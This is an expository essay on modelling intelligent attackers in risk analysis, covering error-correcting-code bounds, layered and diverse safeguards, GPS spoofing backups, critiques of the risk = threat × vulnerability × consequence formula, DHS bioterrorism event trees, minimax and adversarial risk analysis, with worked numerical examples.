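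Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov showed in the 1950s that such codes exist at rates up to 1 − H(0.22), or about 0.24. One can build such a code by adding codewords until every possible string differs from some codeword in at most 22% of its positions. Each codeword rules out about 2^(0.76n) of the 2^n strings of length n, so there is room for at least about 2^(0.24n) codewords. *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) raises this lower bound on the number of codewords by a factor proportional to n. That adds only about log₂ n message bits to a block of n bits, or about 20 bits to a block of a million, so the rate for long blocks stays at about 0.24.

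The rate of any code also has an upper limit. For most of the past fifty years, the best general limit came from a 1977 paper, and it was about 0.42 for codewords that differ in 22% of positions. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, explains how OpenAI and a separate pair of researchers improved it in August 2026. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, tightened it further over part of the range, including around 22%. In October, Salmon (2026), in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, worked out exactly how tight a limit the linear-programming method behind the 1977 paper can give. Salmon's formula gives 0.414 at 22%, so the limit there is now about 0.41.

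| Errors in 11% of the bits | Rate | Bits sent for a 1,000-bit message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, achievable | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| Chosen, known to be possible | 0.24 | about 4,200 |
| Chosen, the most any code could achieve | 0.41 | about 2,400 |

The true limit for chosen errors is between 0.24 and 0.41, but nobody knows exactly where. Even at 0.41, the sender would need about a fifth more bits than for random errors.

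A code that handles random errors well may do much worse against errors chosen by an attacker. A randomly chosen linear code of rate 0.5 can usually correct the errors when close to 11% of the bits are flipped at random. But its closest codewords will differ in only about 11% of positions, so an attacker who knows the code can confuse the receiver by flipping about 5.5% of the bits.

The extra redundancy needed against an attacker largely disappears if the sender and receiver share a secret. Richard Lipton, a computer scientist, showed in 1994 that the sender can use the secret to shuffle the bits and disguise their values before sending them. The attacker still chooses which 11% to flip, but the errors end up in random places once the receiver undoes the shuffling. A code for random errors then works, as long as the attacker doesn't learn the secret.

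### When separation and variety still help

Despite calculations like these, extra safeguards can still stop a capable attacker if the attacker needs a different method to get past each one and defenders notice failed attempts.

Suppose an attacker has to get through three separate barriers, and each try at a barrier succeeds one time in ten. If nobody inspects and repairs the barriers, each one stays open once breached, so the attacker needs an average of ten tries per barrier, or 30 in total. If defenders notice every failed try and restore all the barriers, the attacker has to get through all three in a row, which succeeds one time in a thousand.

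Using safety devices from different makers can reduce the risk that one flaw defeats them all. Suppose each maker's product has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If a plant uses three identical devices, there is a 10% chance that all three are vulnerable. With devices from three makers, that chance falls to 0.1%. This helps if the attacker has to defeat all three. If breaking into any one of them is enough, for example to steal a secret that each of them holds, buying from three makers raises the risk from 10% to 27%.

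A backup of a different design also needs a separate source of information. An aircraft's inertial navigation system measures its own acceleration and turning, so false radio signals can't affect it unless it uses GPS for corrections. Pilots can also use ground beacons or ask controllers to guide them by radar. Franklin (2026) warns in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European aviation regulator, that comparing all these sources quickly adds to a crew's workload. When two sources conflict, the crew also has to work out which one to trust.

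Backups cost money, and airports don't always keep them in good condition. Hunt reports that in 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing equipment.

The backup must also work in the conditions at the time. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny in Russia, where fog made it difficult to land using ground beacons. The pilots turned back after two attempts. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president said that Russian air-defense missiles had exploded near the plane. GPS interference was not the main cause of the crash, but two navigation experts told CNN that the flight would probably have landed at Grozny without it.

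## What changes when attackers respond to the defence?

Better protection at one plant may cause more attacks at the plant next door, because an attacker can switch targets. The attacker's best response to a defence is the action that serves the attacker best once that defence is in place. To know how much a new wall or guard will help, a defender has to work out that response, but a common formula for terrorism risk leaves it out.

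### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a port has a 1% chance of attack each year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $2 billion, multiplying these gives a risk of $10 million a year. The method is the same as for accidents, with an attack as the initiating event. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used versions of it to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, and Ezell and colleagues defended it in 2010 as a useful first indicator.

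Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors. Suppose a stadium holds events on half of all days. On event days, an attack would succeed 80% of the time, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. On other days, it would succeed 20% of the time and kill no one. The average vulnerability is 0.5 and the average consequence is 500 deaths, so the formula gives 250 deaths per attack. But an attack on a random day would kill 400 people on average, because the crowds come on the days when the stadium is easiest to attack. The formula would also wrongly rank the stadium below an office building with a constant vulnerability of 0.5 and 600 people inside, which would score 300. The error is worse if the attacker can read the events calendar and choose an event day, when an attack would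 kill 800 people on average.

Cox also pointed out that the risks of separate targets can't simply be added together. If a town has two bridges, losing either one is a nuisance, so each gets a low score. Losing both cuts the town off, which the sum of two low scores doesn't reflect. The scores also don't show how to spend money, because a high-risk target may be very expensive to protect, while a fence would protect another with half the risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average loss is not enough for a decision maker especially worried about the worst outcomes. This objection applies to accidents as well as attacks.

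The threat term causes the most trouble, because it can change when the other two do. Suppose one attack is coming, and experts give it a 70% chance of hitting a target where the expected loss is 100 and a 30% chance of hitting one where it is 90. The total risk is 70 + 27 = 97. If the defender makes the first target invulnerable, the formula gives a risk of 27. But if the attacker then moves to the second target, the expected loss is 90, so the defence reduces the expected loss by only 7, rather than 70.

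### Seventeen stages of chance

In 2006 DHS completed a computer-based assessment that compared the bioterrorism risks from 28 biological agents. A presidential directive had called for such assessments every two years to help the government decide how to spend its biodefence money.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) borrowed probabilistic risk analysis from reactor safety. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the DHS event tree, which has 17 stages running from the start of an attack to the response. In five of the stages, the authorities might detect or stop the attack. The attacker makes the choices in the other twelve, such as which target to hit. The tree treats all 17 as random events with probabilities that experts supplied.

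The model therefore treated the attacker's choice of target as a random event, like a pipe breaking. The experts could make one choice depend on certain earlier ones, but not on how many people the attack would kill. If the government bought a treatment that halved the deaths from one agent, the simulated attackers would choose that agent as often as before, unless the experts changed their probabilities.

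A National Research Council committee that reviewed the method concluded that this was a fundamental problem. It wrote that in decisions this complex, the probability of an attacker making each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The probabilities in the tree were based on past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust to any weakness they see.

The committee also found simpler faults. DHS had asked its experts for a probability distribution over each probability, which made the work much harder without changing the expected loss. An expert who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 can say 0.3. DHS then divided all its results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and it didn't publish the constant. Readers could see that one agent was twice as risky as another but not whether either would kill ten people or ten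 thousand, so they couldn't judge whether a countermeasure was worth buying. The tree also used the same probabilities for every attack in a series, although the committee thought the first attack would change every assumption in the model.

The committee unanimously wanted an improved assessment. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the existing one until the department had corrected the faults.

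### Chance nodes and decision nodes

The simplest repair keeps the tree but changes the attacker's stages from chance nodes to decision nodes. At these nodes, the analyst assumes that the attacker takes the branch with the greatest expected damage from that point on, rather than averaging over the branches using their probabilities. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes this as one of three replacements for the 2006 model.

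The two kinds of node can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose an attacker has three methods, and experts give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The defender can afford one of two programmes, which reduce the expected damage from each method as follows.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Risk with a chance node | Risk with a decision node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 100 | 60 | 20 | 48 | 100 |
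| Programme X | 100 | 30 | 0 | 29 | 100 |
| Programme Y | 50 | 60 | 20 | 38 | 60 |

Programme X looks better when the attacker's choice of method is modelled as a chance node, because it deals with the methods that the experts consider likely. If the choice is modelled as a decision node instead, X does not reduce the damage, since the attacker uses method 1 with or without it. Programme Y makes the attacker switch to method 2, which limits the damage to 60.

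Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) made this comparison for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, they concluded that treating an adversary's decisions as chance can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. The table shows both effects. If the attacker chooses the most damaging branch, averaging over the branches underestimates the risk, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

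Parnell and colleagues used a defender-attacker-defender model, which has three steps. The defender invests in a defence d, the attacker sees it and picks an attack a, and the defender then responds with whatever measure m the earlier investment made possible, such as handing out a vaccine from a stockpile. If L(d, a) is the expected damage before the response and R(d, a, m) is the amount by which the response reduces it, the defender looks for

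min over d of max over a of [L(d, a) − max over m of R(d, a, m)].

This minimax calculation chooses the defence whose worst possible loss is smallest. The committee acknowledged that it is very conservative. It assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise, and knows which attack would do so. If the attacker wants something else or makes mistakes, the loss will be no greater than calculated, but the defender may have spent money blocking an attack that nobody was going to try.

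Parnell and colleagues still used ordinary risk analysis to estimate what attackers are capable of, how vulnerable the targets are and how bad the consequences would be. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) later compared ordinary risk analysis, methods that model an intelligent adversary, and mixtures of the two on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

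Insurers ran into the problem early. Gordon Woo built the first terrorism model at Risk Management Solutions, a company that estimates catastrophe losses. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that barely a year after September 11 he was saying that the usual methods for natural catastrophes were inadequate for terrorism.

### An attacker who reads the ranking

To use a decision node, the analyst must know how the attacker decides, and some ways of deciding make prediction impossible. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker gets hold of the list and rules out the top two, since the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, since they may be too hard. The attacker then carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. Revising the list wouldn't help,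 because the attacker would apply the same reasoning to the new one.

A different attacker might not know which attack would work and might trust the defender's experts to know. This attacker carries out whichever attack the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would therefore predict the attack correctly, and Brown and Cox note that a random number generator would predict it as well as the experts do.

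The two cases differ only in the attacker's rule. If f(r) is the attack that follows when the defender publishes ranking r, then r predicts the attack correctly only if its top entry is f(r). No ranking meets this condition for the first attacker, and every ranking meets it for the second.

Secrecy would solve both problems, but it would somewhat hinder the officials and companies who need the analysis to plan their defences. Attackers could still find things out for themselves.

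### An attacker who does some research

Brown and Cox's main example shows how that kind of research affects a defender's spending. It uses the two attacks described earlier, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, and an attacker who can carry out only one. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000.

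Conventional analysis predicts attack B and puts the whole budget there. Now suppose, as before, that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work and switches to A if it won't. The attacker then succeeds 72% of the time, so with no defence the expected loss is 720,000 lives. Heavy protection for B saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

and light protection for both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

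Splitting the budget is better by 36,000 lives, even though B really is the more likely attack.

The size of the improvement depends on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox calculate the probability of each attack in three cases. In the last, the attacker can check whether each plan will work, prefers A if both will, and does not attack if neither will. The expected losses follow from those probabilities.

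| What the attacker can check | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Deaths if B has heavy protection | Deaths if both have light protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can check both plans attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. With no defence, that attacker would kill as many people on average as the one who can check only B.

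If the defender doesn't know which row is right, the three pairs of probabilities form an uncertainty set, the probability distributions that the analyst can't rule out. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over this set. With light protection for both targets, the expected loss is at most 144,000 lives, whereas with heavy protection for B it could reach 342,000.

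But if the attacker can't check anything, splitting the budget leads to an extra 60,000 deaths. If the defender thinks the attacker can check either both plans or neither, and puts the chance of both at less than about 23%, protecting B heavily is better on average. The case for splitting the budget therefore depends on how much the defender knows about the attacker's sources.

Some research doesn't affect the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker can learn only whether B's chance of success is 0.8 or 0.4, and whether A's is 0.25 or 0.35. B is the better bet in every case, so the attacker chooses it and the conventional advice is right.

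The attacker in this example wants only to succeed, regardless of how many people die, so the defence never changes the choice of target. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would respond to the defence. With heavy protection at B, a success there would kill only 100,000 people, while attack A would kill 300,000 on average. Unless the attacker could check A first, they would always choose A, and the defender would lose 300,000 lives instead of the 60,000 that conventional analysis predicts. With light protection for both targets, the defender would still lose no more than 144,000.

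Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented the figures below for two types of attack. The defender sees only the bottom row.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

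Type A looks about four times as dangerous, so the defender strengthens the defences against it. But type B succeeds more often for both groups, and looks less dangerous only because the skilled attackers have mostly used type A. If the new defences push everybody towards type B and each group's success rate with it stays the same, the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within every subgroup. A defender who had only the combined figures could not see the reversal. With real data, a defender would also have to be careful about the 91%, since it comes from only eleven attacks.

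### Two sites and one budget

The choice between concentrating and spreading a budget also arises when the attacker has no secrets and just observes the defences. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a fixed budget among sites, assuming that each dollar spent at a site reduces the damage there by a constant amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, but an attacker makes it better to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

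Take two sites where a strike would do damage of 100 and 80, and a budget that can remove 60 in any split. If strikes are random and hit the first site with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, each unit of protection saves 0.3 at the first site and 0.7 at the second. All the money should go to the second, for an expected loss of

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44.

An attacker who sees this will hit the first site and do damage of 100. To prevent that, the defender can reduce the possible damage by 40 at the first site and by 20 at the second. An attack on either site then does damage of 60, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. No other split of the money has a smaller worst case, because moving money from one site to the other raises the damage above 60 at the site that loses it.

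| Amount removed at each site | Damage left at each site | Expected loss, random strikes | Loss if an attacker chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 60 | 100 and 20 | 44 | 100 |
| 33 and 27 | 67 and 53 | 57 | 67 |
| 40 and 20 | 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 |

The middle row divides the budget in proportion to the possible damage. Golany and colleagues describe this as common practice, but they found that it matches neither of the best policies.

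With more sites, the defender lowers the damage a strike would do at the worst ones to a common level and leaves the rest unprotected. In this example, a third site where a strike would do damage of 50 would get no protection, however often lightning struck it. Officials may find that hard to explain to residents.

Some defences avoid the problem because the attacker can't go around them. Suppose the same budget could instead pay for a repair crew that travels to whichever site is hit and reduces the damage there by 45. The attacker could then do at most 55 in damage, and random strikes would do 41 on average. The crew beats both of the best fixed defences, although it removes less damage at any one site than a fixed defence there could. Brown and Cox make a related case for resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover after a disruption. They want governments to spend less effort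 guessing where attackers will strike and more working out which investments would help infrastructure recover.

### Do attackers really move?

All these models assume that attackers notice defences and change their plans. The best-known evidence comes from hijackings. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. Twenty years later, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that tracked several kinds of attack at once. Hijackings fell after screening began, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. They also found that fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, while assassinations increased.

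It's hard to attribute the whole drop in hijackings to the detectors, because at about the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Havana. That agreement would have reduced hijackings by itself. It doesn't obviously explain why other hostage-taking went up, although that rise could have had other causes. Even if terrorists replaced every prevented hijacking with another kind of attack, the detectors wouldn't have been a failure. Terrorists who preferred hijacking presumably had reasons to, and forcing them into their second choice may have left them worse off.

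West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars in the early 1960s, and car thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves there took fewer new cars and more old ones.

*How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?*, a study of attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004, found that terrorists tended to attack places that were easier to reach from their bases or the border, and places closer to centres of government. This is evidence that attackers weigh costs and benefits when choosing targets, but it doesn't show that a new defence at one place sends them to another. The study also found that a long quiet period was a sign of lower risk for most towns but of higher risk for national and regional capitals. An analyst who estimated the danger to a capital from its recent record, as one would for pump failures, would therefore have lowered the estimate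 after a quiet period when they should have raised it.

Attackers blocked by a defence don't always turn to another target or method. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, and found such displacement in about a quarter of the cases they examined. Crime fell in nearby places or in related offences about equally often. Many offenders act on an opportunity and give up when it disappears. Terrorists who spend months on a plan are more likely to look for another way. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) quotes the September 11 commission's finding that terrorists "analyze defenses" and plan accordingly. A defender facing both kinds of attacker would be wrong to assume either full displacement or none.

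### Storms and attackers together

Governments have to protect the same places from storms and from attackers, often with the same money. In the two-site example, let h be the probability that a strike is hostile. Starting from the even split, moving one unit of protection from the first site to the second saves 0.4 in a random strike and costs 1 in a hostile one. Concentrating on the second site is therefore better on average if

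0.4 × (1 − h) > h,

or if h is below 2/7, about 29%. Above that, the defender should leave both sites equally exposed. The attacker doesn't have to be the most common threat to determine the best defence, because the damage from a hostile strike is so much more sensitive to where the gaps are.

That calculation holds constant how often attackers strike and how hard they try. The political scientist Robert Powell published an exploratory model without this assumption in 2007. Zhuang and Bier developed a fuller one the same year. In their model, the attacker chooses how much effort to make after seeing the defence, whereas a storm does not respond to the defence. They found that more defence can lead the attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to try less, because the attack is no longer worth the effort.

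A simple formula that meets their assumptions shows both effects. Suppose that with effort a and defence spending d the chance of damage is a / (a + d). The attacker values the damage at 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker adds effort until another unit stops paying for itself, which happens when 100d / (a + d)² = 1. The best effort is therefore

a = 10√d − d,

for any d up to 100, and nothing beyond that.

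| Defence spending | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

A defender who raises spending from 4 to 25 and expects the attacker's effort to stay at 16 will predict a 39% chance of damage, but the attacker tries harder and the chance is 50%. If the defender then raises spending from 25 to 64 and again assumes the attacker's effort won't change, the prediction is 28%, but the attacker reduces their effort and the chance falls to 20%. A defender who ignores the attacker's response will therefore overrate modest defences and underrate strong ones. They might spend money on modest defences that would have done more good on flood barriers, or give up on security spending just before it starts to deter attackers.

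Zhuang and Bier also compared defences that the attacker can see with defences that stay hidden until the attack. In their model, openness can help the defender. A defender who moves first could always spend the same amount as in secret, so announcing it leaves the defender no worse off, and a larger visible investment may discourage the attacker. This conclusion depends on both sides knowing each other's costs and aims, and on the announcement revealing only how much the defender has spent. The attacker who read the list of five likely attacks learned which attacks the defender had probably neglected, which is more useful than knowing the amount spent. Zhuang and Bier did not expect anyone to use their model for specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate in practice.

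## Can an attacker's choices be given probabilities?

In Zhuang and Bier's model, the defender can work out the attacker's best response because each side knows the other's costs and aims. Real defenders seldom know what an attacker wants, believes or has found out. Some analysts express that uncertainty as a probability for each attack. Others distrust these probabilities and look for a defence that does reasonably well against a range of attackers.

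### The case for probabilities

To a Bayesian, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. It can therefore apply to any uncertain event, including another person's decision. A shopkeeper can think it 70% likely that a rival will cut prices next month, even though the rival will decide. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices meet certain consistency conditions act as if they had assigned a probability to every uncertain event. His conditions do not exclude events that an opponent controls.

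Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied the subjective view of probability to game theory. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A player who takes the subjective view can instead assign probabilities to what the others will do and pick the action with the best expected result. Kadane and Larkey concluded that some familiar distinctions then matter less, such as whether a game has two players or many, while the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more.

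The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach ignores the players' knowledge that they are rational and expect each other to be. He thought game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations about the others even when the players aren't fully rational. His objection is mainly about where the probabilities should come from, and a Bayesian could accept much of it.

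In 2010, Ezell and colleagues took the Bayesian side on terrorism, defending event trees against critics of the government's bioterrorism assessment. They argued that experts can estimate the probabilities of an attacker's choices separately for each defence the government might choose, rather than treating an attack as a random failure like a pipe breaking, and can revise those estimates when new intelligence arrives.

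A defender also has to decide something, with or without a probability. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, give an example in which the US authorities consider putting undercover marshals on flights. They score the outcomes for the authorities from 0 to 100, counting the cost of the marshals as well as the harm from a hijacking. Their figures give these expected scores:

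| | Terrorists try to hijack a plane | They don't try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marshals | 72 | 80 |
| No marshals | 28 | 100 |

If p is the probability that terrorists try, marshals are the better choice when

80 − 8p > 100 − 72p,

or when p is above about 31%. An official who refuses to estimate p still has to send the marshals or keep them at home, and keeping them at home makes sense on these scores only if p is below 31%. The official doesn't need a precise figure, just a view about which side of 31% it is on.

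### The case for preparing for the worst

Brown and Cox object that an attacker chooses using information that the defender's experts don't have, as their examples in the previous section illustrate. The experts may state their own beliefs perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities for planning a defence.

A Bayesian can also assign probabilities to what the attacker might know, but a defender may have even less evidence about that than about which target the attacker prefers.

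The alternative, which Brown and Cox recommend, is to keep a whole uncertainty set, Γ, and pick the defence d with the smallest worst-case expected loss:

min over d of max over p in Γ of E_p[L(d)].

If Γ contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bayesian calculation. If Γ contains every distribution, the calculation is minimax, and the analyst needs no probabilities for the attacker's choice.

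The minimax strategy is sometimes to act at random. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, and a burglar can take $100 if the front door is unguarded when he tries it, or $50 if the back door is. If the guard always watches the front, the burglar uses the back door and takes $50. If the guard rolls a die each night and watches the front two nights in three, the average loss is $33 whichever door the burglar tries. The die is an unaffected variable that the guard has added on purpose, and knowing the odds doesn't help the burglar as long as he can't see the guard or predict the die.

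The example also shows that the two positions are closer than they look. If the guard believed that the burglar tries the front one night in three and the back two nights in three, he would expect to lose $33 a night whichever door he watched. No other belief about the burglar would give him a higher expected loss once he had chosen his best door. Statisticians call this belief the least favourable distribution. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the expected loss under this belief always equals the minimax loss in games like this one. A minimax defender therefore plans as a Bayesian would who held the most pessimistic belief about the attacker.

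PNNL, a US government laboratory, recommended using the least favourable distribution to evaluate detectors that screen shipping containers. It argued that a competent smuggler would probably find that distribution, so a test that left it out would not properly measure what the detector could do.

### Simulating the attacker

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced adversarial risk analysis, which keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker's own decision. That is what the National Research Council committee had wanted from the bioterrorism assessment. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, describe it as an alternative to game theory that solves the problem for one side only. It goes like this:

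1. The analyst scores every combination of defence, attack and outcome from the defender's point of view, and estimates how likely each attack is to succeed against each defence.
2. The analyst describes what the attacker might want and believe. These are uncertain too, so each gets a range of values with probabilities.
3. A computer draws one value from each range. The result is one fully specified imaginary attacker, and the computer finds that attacker's best response to defence d.
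4. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of imaginary attackers who choose attack a becomes the probability p(a | d).
5. The analyst does the same for every other defence, and picks the one with the highest expected score, Σ p(a | d) × ψ(d, a), where ψ(d, a) is the defender's expected score if attack a meets defence d.

Each imaginary attacker takes the best option, so the spread in the final probabilities comes from the analyst's ignorance. An earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema gave each attack a probability in proportion to its expected value for the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would always choose the best attack. Suppose an analyst thinks attack A is worth 60 to the attacker and attack B is worth 40. The proportional rule gives A a probability of 60%, however sure the analyst is of those values. Adversarial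 risk analysis gives A 100% if the analyst is certain of both values, and 84% if the estimated difference of 20 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20.

### An insider who would rather fail

In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) applied the method to an invented organisation that fears an attack by one of its staff. The organisation can buy software that detects anomalies and tracks where data came from, train its staff in information security, or carry out random audits. The insider sees the organisation's choice and then mounts a small, medium or large attack. The attack succeeds or fails, and the organisation may or may not catch the insider. The organisation then decides whether to upgrade its defences.

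Joshi and colleagues calculated the organisation's expected score for each combination, then averaged over attack sizes, once with probabilities that the organisation guessed directly and once with probabilities from 1,000 simulated insiders.

| Defence | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Average, guessed probabilities | Average, simulated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
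| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Staff training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Training scores better overall under the organisation's guesses, while anomaly detection scores better under the simulation. Anomaly detection has the better score in every column for a single attack size, so training can score better overall only if the choice of defence changes what the insider does. The organisation had guessed that anomaly detection would lead the insider to choose a small attack 80% of the time. Small attacks give the worst scores because they succeed more often and are harder to trace, and the scores don't include how much a successful attacker steals. In the simulation, insiders facing anomaly detection chose a large attack 84% of the time.

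Oddly, the 84% arises because the simulated insider picks the large attack because it is the most likely to fail. Joshi and colleagues assumed that the insider badly wants the organisation to leave its defences alone afterwards. They also assumed that the insider expects no upgrade after most failed attacks, but almost always expects one after a large attack that succeeds. With the averages of their inputs, a large attack against anomaly detection is worth about 81 to the insider if it fails and about −52 if it succeeds, even though they describe the insider as better off succeeding undetected. A thief who mostly wanted the data would behave differently, and the probabilities would change.

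Minimax also selects anomaly detection here, without the simulation. The worst score is −13 with anomaly detection, −23.5 with training and −62.5 with audits. The simulation therefore adds little in this case, but in others the defence with the best worst case may perform poorly against likely attackers.

A second version of the model includes the organisation's culture. Staff who feel spied on may stop reporting suspicious behaviour, while well-trained colleagues may stop an attack before it starts. Anomaly detection still prevents more attacks than training (80% against 59%), but training costs less and comes out best with both sets of probabilities. Some of the published scores for the simulated case don't follow from the paper's inputs, but recalculating them still puts training first. So the recommendation depends on whether the analyst models the other employees, as well as on what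 the attacker is thinking. Joshi and colleagues say that adversarial risk analysis still needs a way to test how much errors in the inputs affect its advice.

### Where the guessing stops

An attacker who can't see the defence has to guess it, and guessing well requires considering what the defender expects the attacker to do. The analyst then needs to know what the attacker believes about the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and so on without end.

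Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming common knowledge. In the simplest version, each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Harsanyi's version allows private information but requires all players to start from the same probabilities for what that information might be. Rios and Rios Insua consider even this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides work hard to hide such information. They model as many levels of the regress as they have information for, put a deliberately vague distribution on the next level, and check whether a different distribution there would change the advice.

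Their marshals example has two kinds of terrorist. The authorities think there is an 80% chance that they face the first kind, who can analyse the authorities' own decision. The model follows that analysis down one level, then assumes that these terrorists could think the authorities put the chance of a hijacking attempt anywhere from 0 to 100%. The authorities know less about how the second kind thinks, so they assume that these terrorists put the chance of marshals at around 75%. In 10,000 simulated cases of each kind, 84% of the first and 39% of the second try to hijack a plane, which gives a weighted average of 75%. The expected score is 74 with marshals and 46 without them.

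Both 84% and 39% are above the 31% at which marshals become worthwhile, so the authorities could be quite wrong about the mix of terrorists and still make the right choice. If the figure for the second kind had been 25%, the right choice would have depended on the mix.

The regress is shorter when the attacker sees the defence before acting, as the insider did, because the attacker doesn't have to guess it. But the insider still had to guess whether the organisation would upgrade its defences afterwards, and that guess led to the strange preference for failure.

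Simulated attackers also choose more consistently than people do. *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory* (Merrick and Leclerc, 2014) cites experiments in which people depart from expected utility in regular ways, such as minding losses more than they value equal gains and responding too little to differences in probability. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who reason in different ways, including some who act at random. An analyst can mix these types in the simulation but has to decide how common each one is, usually with very little evidence.

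### Comparing the methods

Merrick and Parnell applied event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game-theoretic models and combinations of these to the same illustrative container-screening problem. They compared each method's assumptions, the probabilities it needed and the level of risk it calculated. The hardest judgement was the probability of each attacker decision, especially because attackers adapt to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and the defender-attacker-defender model broke that judgement into smaller ones and showed how the risk shifted when the defence changed.

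This is a good reason to prefer them for thinking through a problem. It doesn't show that their probabilities are more accurate, because an illustrative problem has no data on real smugglers to check them against.

Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, similarly compared adversarial risk analysis with standard game theory, for a security agency that monitors websites for terrorist suspects. The agency can have experts look through visitors' profiles by hand, or use software to flag suspicious ones first. Adversarial risk analysis generally gave more cautious advice about the software, but took more computing. Gil and Parra-Arnau preferred it because it didn't require the agency and the suspects to know each other's aims.

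### Attacks that come at a steady rate

Some attacks have usable statistics. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes experiments in Sweden in the 1990s in which researchers invited undergraduates to break into a distributed computer system and recorded what they did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the first, beginners are still learning and seldom succeed. In the second, they work through the standard methods and break in much more often. In the third, they have run out of standard methods and must invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

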